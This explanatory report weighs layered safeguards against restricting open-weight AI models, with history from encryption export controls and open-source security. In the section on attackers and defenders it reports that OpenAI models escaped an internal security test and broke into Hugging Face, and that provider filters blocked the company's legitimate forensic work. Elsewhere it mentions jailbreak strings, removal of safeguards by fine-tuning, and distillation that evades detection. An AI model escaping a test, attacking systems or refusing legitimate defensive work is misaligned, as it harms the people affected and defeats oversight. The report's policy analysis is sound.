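# Layered Safeguards for Open AI Models as an Alternative to Restricting Access

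## What an open model is and who stands between it and its users

An open model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter without asking its developer. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published such models. Researchers study how they work, companies build products on them, and a hospital can run one on its own machines to keep patient records in-house. People have also used them to make sexual images of others without their consent. Because the developer cannot supervise a model once it is on someone else's computer, governments and companies disagree about what to do. Some would limit who gets the most capable models, while others would leave the models available and place safeguards at the points between the model and the person it might harm: the download site, the service that runs the model, the app, and the social network where the output appears.

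### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, a program shows the model examples (trillions of word fragments, for a language model) and adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to what the developer wants. Anyone with the finished weights, suitable software and powerful enough chips can run the model without the training data.

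Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It takes far less data and computing power than training from scratch, so a small team can do it. The research group LMSYS turned Meta's Llama into the chatbot Vicuna this way, and another team made a medical version called Meditron. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach their own models to refuse dangerous requests.

With a closed model, the weights stay on the computers of the developer or a licensed partner. Customers send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program calls another). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, distinguishes seven levels between fully closed and fully open. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through one particular app, such as Midjourney's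 image generator. The third level offers an API, and the fourth also lets customers fine-tune the model through the API. At the fifth, which includes Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, anyone can download the weights. The last two levels add the training data and code, one with restrictions on use and one without.

In this report, an "open model" is any model with downloadable weights. Many people loosely call all such models "open source". When Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), it found none that came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. That gap matters a good deal for reproducing or auditing a model but much less for misuse, since the weights alone let a person run and change the model.

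A model is also only one part of the system people use, and much of the case for safeguards outside the model's weights depends on that distinction. A chatbot combines a model with an interface and often a content filter, which is a separate program that checks what goes in or comes out. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating safety measures as part of the whole system rather than of the model, because a model lacks context about who is asking and why.

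### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that runs its own closed model can watch for patterns of abuse, slow a suspicious customer's requests, close the account, and fix a fault for everyone at once. A company that publishes its model's weights can do none of this for the downloaded copies. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that studied open models in 2024, described developers of these models as giving up sight of their users and control over them. They cannot moderate what people do or withdraw anyone's access.

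Developers also cannot recall an open model. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, can delete a listing, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has the file can pass it on. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could take the file down. A developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can reverse an open release, whereas a company that keeps its model closed can still open it later.

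An open model's weights carry whatever the developer trained into them, including the tendency to refuse some requests. People who have the weights can remove that tendency with further training. Tse and colleagues sort potential abusers into four tiers: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with the resources of an AI company. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards themselves, but once one capable team has done so and uploaded the result, an ordinary user only needs to download it.

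Safeguards on closed models sometimes fail too. Users find phrasings that get round the refusals ("jailbreaks"), and some customers have fine-tuned the safeguards away through the company's own API. But unlike the developer of an open model, the company can notice and respond.

### The actors on the way

Policy debates long focused on the developer. In April 2024, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, and GitHub, the code-sharing site, held a workshop to identify who else handles an open model before it reaches users. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang mapped these participants in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. The whole chain, from training to use, is called the stack.

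| Actor | Examples | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and cloud provider | Nvidia, Amazon Web Services | Who buys chips or rents machines | Sales and rentals to a customer |
| Data provider | Common Crawl, LAION | Its own datasets | Harmful material going into them |
| Developer | Meta, Mistral | The model before release; afterwards, public discussion and reports | The release itself; dangerous material in training |
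| Host | Hugging Face, GitHub, Civitai | Uploaded models, their descriptions, complaints | Listings and downloads on its own site |
| Adapter | LMSYS, Databricks | The version it has changed | Loss of safeguards in that version |
| API provider | Hugging Face, where it runs models online | Requests, answers and customer accounts | A request, or a customer |
| Application builder | Midjourney, Meta AI | What users do inside the product | A request, a user or a feature |
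| Distribution platform | Facebook, YouTube, Apple's App Store | Apps and content that reach the public | Their spread |
| User | Companies, patients, chatbot users | Their own use | Their own use |

Srikumar and colleagues develop safeguards mainly for the developer, adapter, host and application builder. The entries for cloud and data companies are inferences from those companies' positions in the chain. The original map groups API providers, which run a model on their own computers and sell access to it, with application builders. They have a separate row here because one API provider can handle traffic from many applications, and so may notice a pattern that no single builder would. A host that lets visitors run models on its site is in the same position. Evaluators such as METR test models at several stages and have no fixed place in the order.

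The order is only a convenience. A model may be fine-tuned twice or not at all, and one company may be the cloud provider, developer and platform at once.

### One request by two routes

Suppose a fraudster wants a letter that appears to come from a bank and asks customers to confirm their passwords. He opens a writing app that runs on an open model. The app's builder can screen his request with a content filter. If the request passes, the app forwards it to an API provider, which may run its own filter and can log which customer sent the request. The model may refuse. If it writes the letter, the text goes back through the same companies, either of which can block it, or find it in the logs later and cut off the account. To reach his victims, the letter must still get past an email service's spam filter and perhaps the bank's fraud team.

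Now suppose he downloads the same model and runs it at home. The application builder and the API provider are no longer involved, so their filters and logs don't apply. The host knows that someone downloaded a file but learns nothing about the letter. Its rules mostly constrain people who upload models under a registered name, as Srikumar and colleagues point out, and have much less effect on people who download them. The developer's only remaining safeguard is the model's trained refusals, which the fraudster can remove himself or avoid by choosing a copy from which someone else has already removed them. He still has to get past the defences on the receiving end, which are the email service, the bank, and the wariness of whoever opens the letter.

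Hardware limits how many people can run a model at home. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, took at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000, excluding the servers. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. Users of the largest models therefore tend to rent machines from a cloud company, which at least knows who its customer is, or to go through an API provider, which restores most of the first route. However, writing a fake bank letter hardly requires the largest model. The cost barrier also falls over time. According to an August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year or less.

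### Misuse and careless use

People who, unlike the fraudster, intend no harm also cause a great deal of trouble. Srikumar and colleagues ask policymakers to distinguish deliberate misuse from what they call reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed choices.

A clinic that fine-tunes an open model on its own harmless paperwork may weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to, as happened with this kind of fine-tuning in research cited by Tse and colleagues. The clinic's assistant may then answer questions the original model would have declined, and the clinic may not find out until a patient receives such an answer. Good documentation and a ready-made filter such as Meta's Llama Guard would help, because the clinic wants its product to be safe and will use them. A fraudster will delete the filter. Against malicious users, Srikumar and colleagues put more emphasis on public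 safety measures outside the AI system, such as security protocols at biological laboratories or teaching people to recognise fabricated media.

Carelessness often creates opportunities for malicious use. For example, an app builder who never thought about filters has given a convenient tool to people who would not know how to run a model themselves.

### Restricting access and the layered alternative

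Restricting access means limiting who may obtain a model's weights. A company can withhold them permanently, license them to selected partners, or stage the release, starting with a few trusted testers and giving more people access as evidence comes in. Governments can impose export controls or forbid publication.

Two releases from 2026 show how much these measures differ. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks unaided, and gave it first to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The Chinese company Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then widened access and finally published the weights.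 Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, offer this as a model of responsible staging. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, say GLM-5.3 came out "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Both descriptions can be true, because staging allows time for testing and repair, but once the weights are public the developer has no more control than if it had published them at the start.

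Layered mitigation, the rival proposal, leaves the weights available and divides the work of preventing, detecting and responding to harm among the actors in the stack. Srikumar and colleagues illustrate it with sexual images made without consent. The developer screens such material out of the training data, the host removes models that people have tailored to produce it, the application builder adds detection and a way to report abuse, and the social network limits the spread of whatever gets through. In Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*, the organisers stated that the aim was to reduce harm from open models "without hindering their accessibility". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives another reason for work beyond the developer, which is that prevention alone is not dependable once weights are public.

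The two proposals partly overlap. Staged release is on the Partnership on AI's own list of safeguards, and hardly anyone who favours restriction wants to remove the other layers. The two sides disagree about whether restriction or the other layers should be the main protection for the most capable models. In 2024 NTIA advised the US government not to restrict weights for the time being, but to monitor the field closely and keep the ability to act quickly. The government considered a ban again in the summer of 2026 and, by Mozilla's account, decided against it.

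By then open models were close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the leading open models' scores on 3 December and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached each one. A closed model had matched the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days earlier, and that of Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, 177 days earlier. Epoch AI, using a different index, had put the average gap at four months in May. The gap is somewhat larger in hacking. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from about half a year before. Companies may have had stronger models in private, so these figures probably understate the closed developers' lead. They still imply that when one company withholds a model, the public will probably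 be able to download one about as capable for free within a year, unless the other developers hold back as well.

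## The argument for spreading safeguards, and the case against it

The argument for leaving open models available and placing safeguards elsewhere developed over about six months in three texts. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla drew up with Columbia University in October 2023, made the political claim that tight control of AI by a few companies is itself a danger. That December, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) published *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief that considered, for each feared misuse, which step towards the harm was easiest to block. In March 2024, two members of that group, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in the essay *AI safety is not a model property* that the model is often the wrong place to look for safety.

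With some later additions, the argument comes down to these claims:

- Whether an output does harm depends on context that the model cannot see.
- Some other step on the way to the harm is often easier to block than the model.
- Restriction leaks, or moves use to places where nobody is watching.
- Restriction concentrates power in the companies that keep access.
- Restriction slows defenders, who need capable models too.

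The claims about context and later steps are reasons to put safeguards outside the model. Someone could accept the claims about leaks, power and defenders, which are reasons not to restrict access, and still doubt that the later safeguards work.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest early statement of the opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They worried mainly about future models that could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They accepted that open publication had done more good than harm so far, but argued that developers should not publish some future models, "at least not initially".

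### Context the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. A phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. They make a similar point about propaganda. In research they cite, true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask a model that refuses to write falsehoods for accurate news summaries and add the misleading frame afterwards.

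Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They first listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. They added that a developer may still reasonably block all nudity, because legitimate users would lose little, whereas they would lose a great deal if it blocked all emails. Cullen O'Keefe's reply to the essay, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), argues that blanket statements either way are unhelpful and that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, a view the nudity example somewhat supports.

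If one request reveals too little to identify misuse, someone who can see many requests from the same account is best placed to recognise it. Narayanan and Kapoor call monitoring a notable safety advantage of closed models. They think it is far easier than building safety into a model, because an investigator can read hundreds of a customer's requests and sometimes compare them with a finished attack. The risk of prosecution or a closed account may also deter some people. They propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That would cover an API provider running an open model, but a person running one at home has no account for anyone to examine. The model's lack of context is therefore a good reason to put safeguards outside the weights, but it doesn't show that publishing the weights is safe.

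### Blocking a later step

For each harm, Bommasani and colleagues looked for a choke point, a step that most routes to the harm pass through and that a few actors can block. Propagandists can already write cheaply and struggle mainly to reach an audience, so the group considered social networks a better target for policy than models. Phishing emails must get past mail filters, and browsers and operating systems block much of the malware they carry. On biological weapons, they argued in 2023 that the relevant information was also on Wikipedia, and that an attacker would still need the skill and equipment to produce and release a pathogen. They suggested checking buyers of biological sequences, such as made-to-order DNA.

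Two of their examples fit the argument less well. For voice-cloning scams, in which a caller imitates a relative who needs money, they named no strong later safeguard. They noted that closed services deter some fraud by asking for a credit card and tracing audio back to the customer who made it. For sexual images made without consent, they found that open image models seemed to pose a distinct risk and that safeguards on closed models worked comparatively well. They did not settle whether action by Civitai and the social networks would work better than action on the models.

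That harm was also the best documented on their list, but the restriction under discussion at the time would not have covered image generators. It was a licence for models that take enormous computing power to train, and image generators take far less.

Seger and colleagues doubted that later defences would be ready in time. They described defensive uses of AI as technically underdeveloped and hard to deploy across a whole society. If those defences fall short, a government can still withdraw a closed model, but not an open one. The US government abruptly withdrew two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, in June 2026 over security concerns, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Seger and colleagues also noted that anyone could switch off the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code.

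The hardest case for the layered approach is the person who runs a model alone. Tse and colleagues describe the sites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as "the main remaining levers" after release. Neither does much against someone like the fraudster writing his bank letter at home, so the argument there depends almost entirely on defences outside AI. Defences against phishing are decades old and fairly good, but the later layers may offer very little protection from a harm that has no dependable defence on the receiving end.

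### Leaks and delays

Leaks play only a small part in the three founding texts, and some of the best evidence of leaks comes from the other side of the debate. Early in 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Seger and colleagues recount that someone leaked the weights about a week later. They expect such leaks to be frequent, since the weights usually fit in a file of under 256 gigabytes that people can share without a trace.

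Competitors can also build their own version. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million at the time, and that an equally strong model would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. Another method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, through a platform designed to evade detection. If Kratsios is right, a competitor obtained a good part of Fable's abilities from its outputs, even though its weights were secret.

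Restriction might also move use out of sight. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that closing access on its own sends the security problem to "less visible and less governable spaces". That seems right about determined users, but less so about casual users, who are deterred by a deleted listing.

This evidence suggests that restrictions tend to be temporary. A temporary restriction can still be worth having if defenders use the time, as Project Glasswing's partners did. Seger and colleagues expected some withheld models to become safe to publish once society had better defences. A restriction should therefore be judged by how long the delay lasts and how much defenders can repair during it.

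### Who holds the power

The signatories of the 2023 statement warned that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition. Bommasani and colleagues explained how. A closed developer decides how customers may use its model, while a company with its own copy of the weights can decide for itself. If many products depend on one closed model, they also share its faults. A law that applies the same rules to all developers may also burden open developers much more. One American bill at the time could have made developers liable for harm done with their models. A closed developer can manage that risk by supervising its customers, but an open developer would be liable for copies that strangers had altered.

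Seger and colleagues replied that society can get many of the same benefits in other ways. Researchers and auditors can have special access to a closed model, developers can release models in stages, and the public can have a say in how companies develop and share AI. They also doubted that publishing weights takes much power away from large companies. Only those companies, some governments and a few rich start-ups could afford to train the most capable models, and a company that publishes its model can use volunteers' improvements in its own products. But when a company offers special access, it still decides who gets it, which is much of what the signatories objected to.

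### Attackers and defenders

The 2023 signatories also claimed that public access and scrutiny make a technology safer. Seger and colleagues accepted this for most ordinary software but expected highly capable AI to be different. Attackers can study an open model's weights for weaknesses. Defenders need time to find those weaknesses too, and the fixes are difficult and may never reach copies already in use.

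One experiment cited in this debate can support either side. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to calculate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Publishing the open models' weights thus exposed weaknesses in closed models, but it also let outside researchers find and report a serious flaw in them.

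The best-known example supporting the defenders' argument is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. An autonomous AI agent entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials, and spread through the company's internal systems over a weekend. Staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' filters blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending any of the stolen credentials outside the company. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI revealed that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from an internal security test.

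Closed models carried out the attack and then refused to help with the defence. The refusals also support Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context, because the filters could not tell an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed-model companies could solve part of the problem by vetting defenders in advance and relaxing the filters for them, but that would not help a small company that had never applied, or one that couldn't send its data elsewhere. The episode shows why a defender might want an open model ready before an attack, but one incident cannot show whether publishing a more capable model helps defenders more than attackers.

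### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the same day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It was the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot said in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models tested. People could use K3 immediately through Moonshot's services, and the company released the weights on 27 July.

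The US government reacted before then. Within days officials were discussing a ban on the most advanced Chinese models, as Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Meta, responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including Google and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

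The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they opposed prohibition. They argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Much of the letter concerned competition, cost and American leadership, with a comparison to open-source software. The letter argued against restriction more than it argued for layered safeguards, since it contained no plan for who should do what to prevent misuse.

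Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He said the testing would have to be global and include China to work.

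The two texts agree on much. Both reject a blanket ban on open models and accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Both also accept that open models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. Both want targeted legal and commercial measures against abuse of distillation, although the letter's signatories were keener to defend the technique itself. The signatories also praised rigorous evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but did not call for making either compulsory.

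They disagree about whether broad access would help defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. In his example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. If he is right, the choke points that Bommasani and colleagues relied on in 2023 would fail against pandemic weapons, the case that matters most.

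They also disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and Amodei wanted tests before release. Amodei has the stronger position for the most severe harms, because a released model can't be withdrawn once someone has demonstrated the harm. But he did not say what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making market access conditional on passing, which amounts to restricting access to any model that fails.

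The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the administration turned to making American models more competitive after protests from Silicon Valley. In November officials were considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. They hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

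### Commercial interests

Both positions suited the companies that took them. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run the models, Hugging Face hosts the model files, and Meta and Mistral have published models of their own. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

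Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to go public. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his aim. He did want chip controls and action on distillation, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

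Google and OpenAI fit the pattern less well, since they sell mostly closed models but signed anyway, if late. The 2023 signatories included people from Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but also the journalist Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had no models to sell. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2024 that much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons had come from groups funded by a handful of organisations in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which some members worry a great deal about AI catastrophe. These interests are a reason to ask each side for evidence, particularly on the balance between attack and defence, on which both the letter and the reply contained little.

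### What would test the claims

Most of the argument is open to testing, at least in part.

| Claim | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Misuse looks like ordinary use | Show reviewers single requests and then whole account histories. Count the abusers they catch and the innocent users they block. |
| A later step can stop the harm | Have testers use an open model with its safeguards removed, and count the attempts that get past mail filters, DNA suppliers or social networks. |
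| Restriction leaks or moves use elsewhere | Time the gap between a restricted model and the first open one that matches it. Track where users go after a host removes a model. |
| Restriction concentrates power | Compare prices, market shares and the number of independent developers before and after a new rule. |
| Access favours defenders | Give attacking and defending teams the same model. Compare the time to a working attack with the time to repair real systems. |

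Some of this evidence already exists. Researchers have measured how long open models lag behind closed ones, which helps in estimating how much time a restriction gains. But nobody knows how long the lag would be if every developer restricted access. Evidence on monitoring is scarcer. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring works.

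How much concentration of power to accept for a given reduction in risk is a question of values that no experiment can settle. For the gravest harms, researchers can test only substitutes for the real thing, often on a small scale. In one trial, ten novices used Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and ten used an unreleased model called Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives average scores of 6.6 points for the Kimi group and 0.4 for the Beam group, but a single participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

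## What open-source software and encryption controls show

People who favour open models often appeal to the history of computing. The July 2026 letter compared open models with open-source software, which anyone may read, change and share. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) cites the American export controls on encryption in early web browsers as counterproductive. Those controls show what happened when a government restricted a technology that people could copy. Open-source software is a better test of whether openness makes a technology safer, because programmers have spent decades finding and repairing its flaws in public.

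### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. The 128-bit keys that were standard in online commerce by 1999 have far too many possible values for that.

American law treated encryption software as a weapon. In 1994 the State Department refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits, according to *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, a history by New America, a think tank that favours strong encryption. Officials wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it, and the Justice Department investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after PGP, his free program for encrypting email, reached users abroad. When the engineer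 Phil Karn asked to send a cryptography textbook overseas, officials said he could export the book freely, but a disk with the same code on it was strictly controlled.

Netscape, which made an early web browser, developed SSL under these rules to encrypt traffic between browsers and websites. The two sides agreed on a key using RSA, which needs much longer keys than the traffic encryption does for the same protection. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) recounts that exported software could use RSA keys of at most 512 bits. Apple, Microsoft and Lotus also made weaker versions of their products for foreign customers. According to New America, many companies could not afford to maintain two versions, so the controls also weakened the software Americans used.

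In April 1993 the White House also proposed the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt phone calls but split a copy of every key between two government agencies. Only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Officials then offered to relax the export limits for companies that deposited their keys with an approved third party, but industry and Congress disliked that too.

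### How the controls ended

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. Its source code, the version of a program that people write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that the licensing rules violated the constitutional protection of free speech. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules let officials refuse a licence on vague grounds, with no firm deadline and no court review. The dissenting judge thought that people exported such code mainly for what it did and that few recipients cared about the ideas in it.

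The court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Before the rehearing, the government loosened the rules, and the court sent the case back. Bernstein continued to argue that the rules were too burdensome, but lost in 2003 for lack of standing.

The government itself ended most of the controls in stages. In late 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which still required licences. From 1998, companies could export products with 56-bit keys without a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (January 2000) then allowed exports of any key length to non-government customers, in many cases after a technical review. Anyone publishing free source code only had to email the bureau its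 location. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence unless the product was an ordinary retail one, and restrictions on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained.

By then the controls were becoming less effective. New America cites a 1999 George Washington University survey that found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. These products were about as good as American ones. The controls had probably delayed the spread of strong encryption, as officials intended, but outsiders can't easily judge how much intelligence gathering that delay preserved.

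The damage from the export limits is easier to document. In March 2015, fifteen years after the limits ended, researchers announced an attack named FREAK. Many websites still accepted the old 512-bit export keys, and bugs in several browsers let an attacker who intercepted a connection force it to use them. A computer could by then break such a key within hours. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* found that 36.7% of encrypted web servers with certificates that browsers trust were vulnerable at first, a share that later fell to 6.5%. The website of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency, was among those affected.

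New America also credits the end of the controls with helping to start the internet economy. Bernstein, who had fought the controls for years, doubts this. On the cr.yp.to blog (2024), he notes that Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were still in force. He thinks continued controls would have limited the security of online commerce rather than its growth.

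Police and intelligence agencies found other ways to get information. A 1994 law required telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps, though not to decrypt what customers had encrypted themselves. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and bypass encryption in other ways. In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to help unlock the iPhone of Syed Farook, one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting, but dropped its demand after an outside party supplied a way into the phone. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* treats that dispute as a continuation of the 1990s disputes over encryption.

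Breaking into one suspect's phone leaves everyone else's encryption intact, whereas weakening an encryption standard does the same kind of harm as the export rules did. In both cases, the agencies had somewhere else to look for the information they wanted. Safeguards outside an AI model similarly depend on there being somewhere else to intervene, and how far that is true varies greatly from one harm to another.

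### How open-source projects repair flaws

Most programs include free components that other people wrote, called libraries. A flaw in one library can therefore affect thousands of products. Projects usually handle a serious flaw in this order:

1. Someone finds the flaw and reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who run the project. Both sides agree to keep it quiet for a limited time, often up to 90 days. This is called coordinated disclosure.
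2. The maintainers find the faulty lines, write a correction (a patch), and have others review it.
3. An authorised organisation assigns the flaw a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to the same problem.
4. The maintainers publish the patch and a description of the flaw.
5. Every product that contains the library needs an update, and its users have to install it.

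The last step is usually the slowest, and speed matters because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Companies often do not know which libraries are in the products they use. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised federal agencies to keep an inventory of these components. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that CISA also encouraged agencies to write their own fixes when a project has not yet released one, and to share improvements with everyone.

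Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, tested almost every part of this process. Log4j is a free library that programs use to record events. A feature added in 2013 unintentionally allowed a program that recorded a certain line of text to fetch and run code from an attacker's computer. Typing the line into a chat box or a login form could be enough. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately in November 2021, but details became public on 9 December, before most users had a fix. The volunteer maintainers released a patch within about a day. Outsiders soon found that it was incomplete, and the project needed three more releases that month.

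The flaw had been in the public code for eight years. Publishing code lets people inspect it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. But once people knew about the flaw, anyone could trace it, test the patch and report what it missed. Installing the patch everywhere was harder, and in 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

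The xz backdoor was deliberately planted in file-compression tools that are part of most Linux systems. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, and an overstretched maintainer eventually let this person publish releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers. Jia Tan had disguised most of the code as test data and put a crucial piece only in the packaged download, not in the public code that reviewers would normally read.

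Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to the xz files and published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the compromised releases had reached mainly test versions of Linux. The discovery was lucky, and projects can't rely on someone investigating such a small delay. But Freund could examine the files and work out what they did without asking a company for permission.

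ITPro's *CISA wants closer ties with open source developers* describes how CISA had already begun working with the main package repositories, the sites from which programmers download libraries. In October, advisers to CISA (2024) said they expected attacks on open-source software to increase, and criticised "willful ignorance" about the security of the components that companies depend on. The neglect is striking given the software's value. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source* (Cable and Black, 2024), published on CISA's website, cites a paper from Harvard and the University of Toronto estimating that the world's open-source software cost $4.15 billion to produce and has created $8.8 trillion in value.

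### Open tools for attack and defence

Cable and Black also discuss security tools that serve both attackers and defenders. Metasploit, a well-known example, is a free collection of ready-made attacks that companies use to test their own systems and criminals use on other people's. Cable and Black report that security experts generally agree that publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get them anyway. Cable and Black expect society to benefit from open AI models in a similar way. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, go further and describe the benefits of open models for safety as "a natural extension" of that debate.

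The consensus deserves some weight because it comes from people who deal with attacks for a living, but it is a professional judgement, not a measurement. It also depends on what defenders can do with a tool. When a company attacks its own network with Metasploit, it finds a hole and closes it, and criminals can no longer use the same attack. An AI model that finds software flaws may help in much the same way. But as Amodei argued in his reply to the July letter, a model that helped design a dangerous virus would give defenders no such quick repair.

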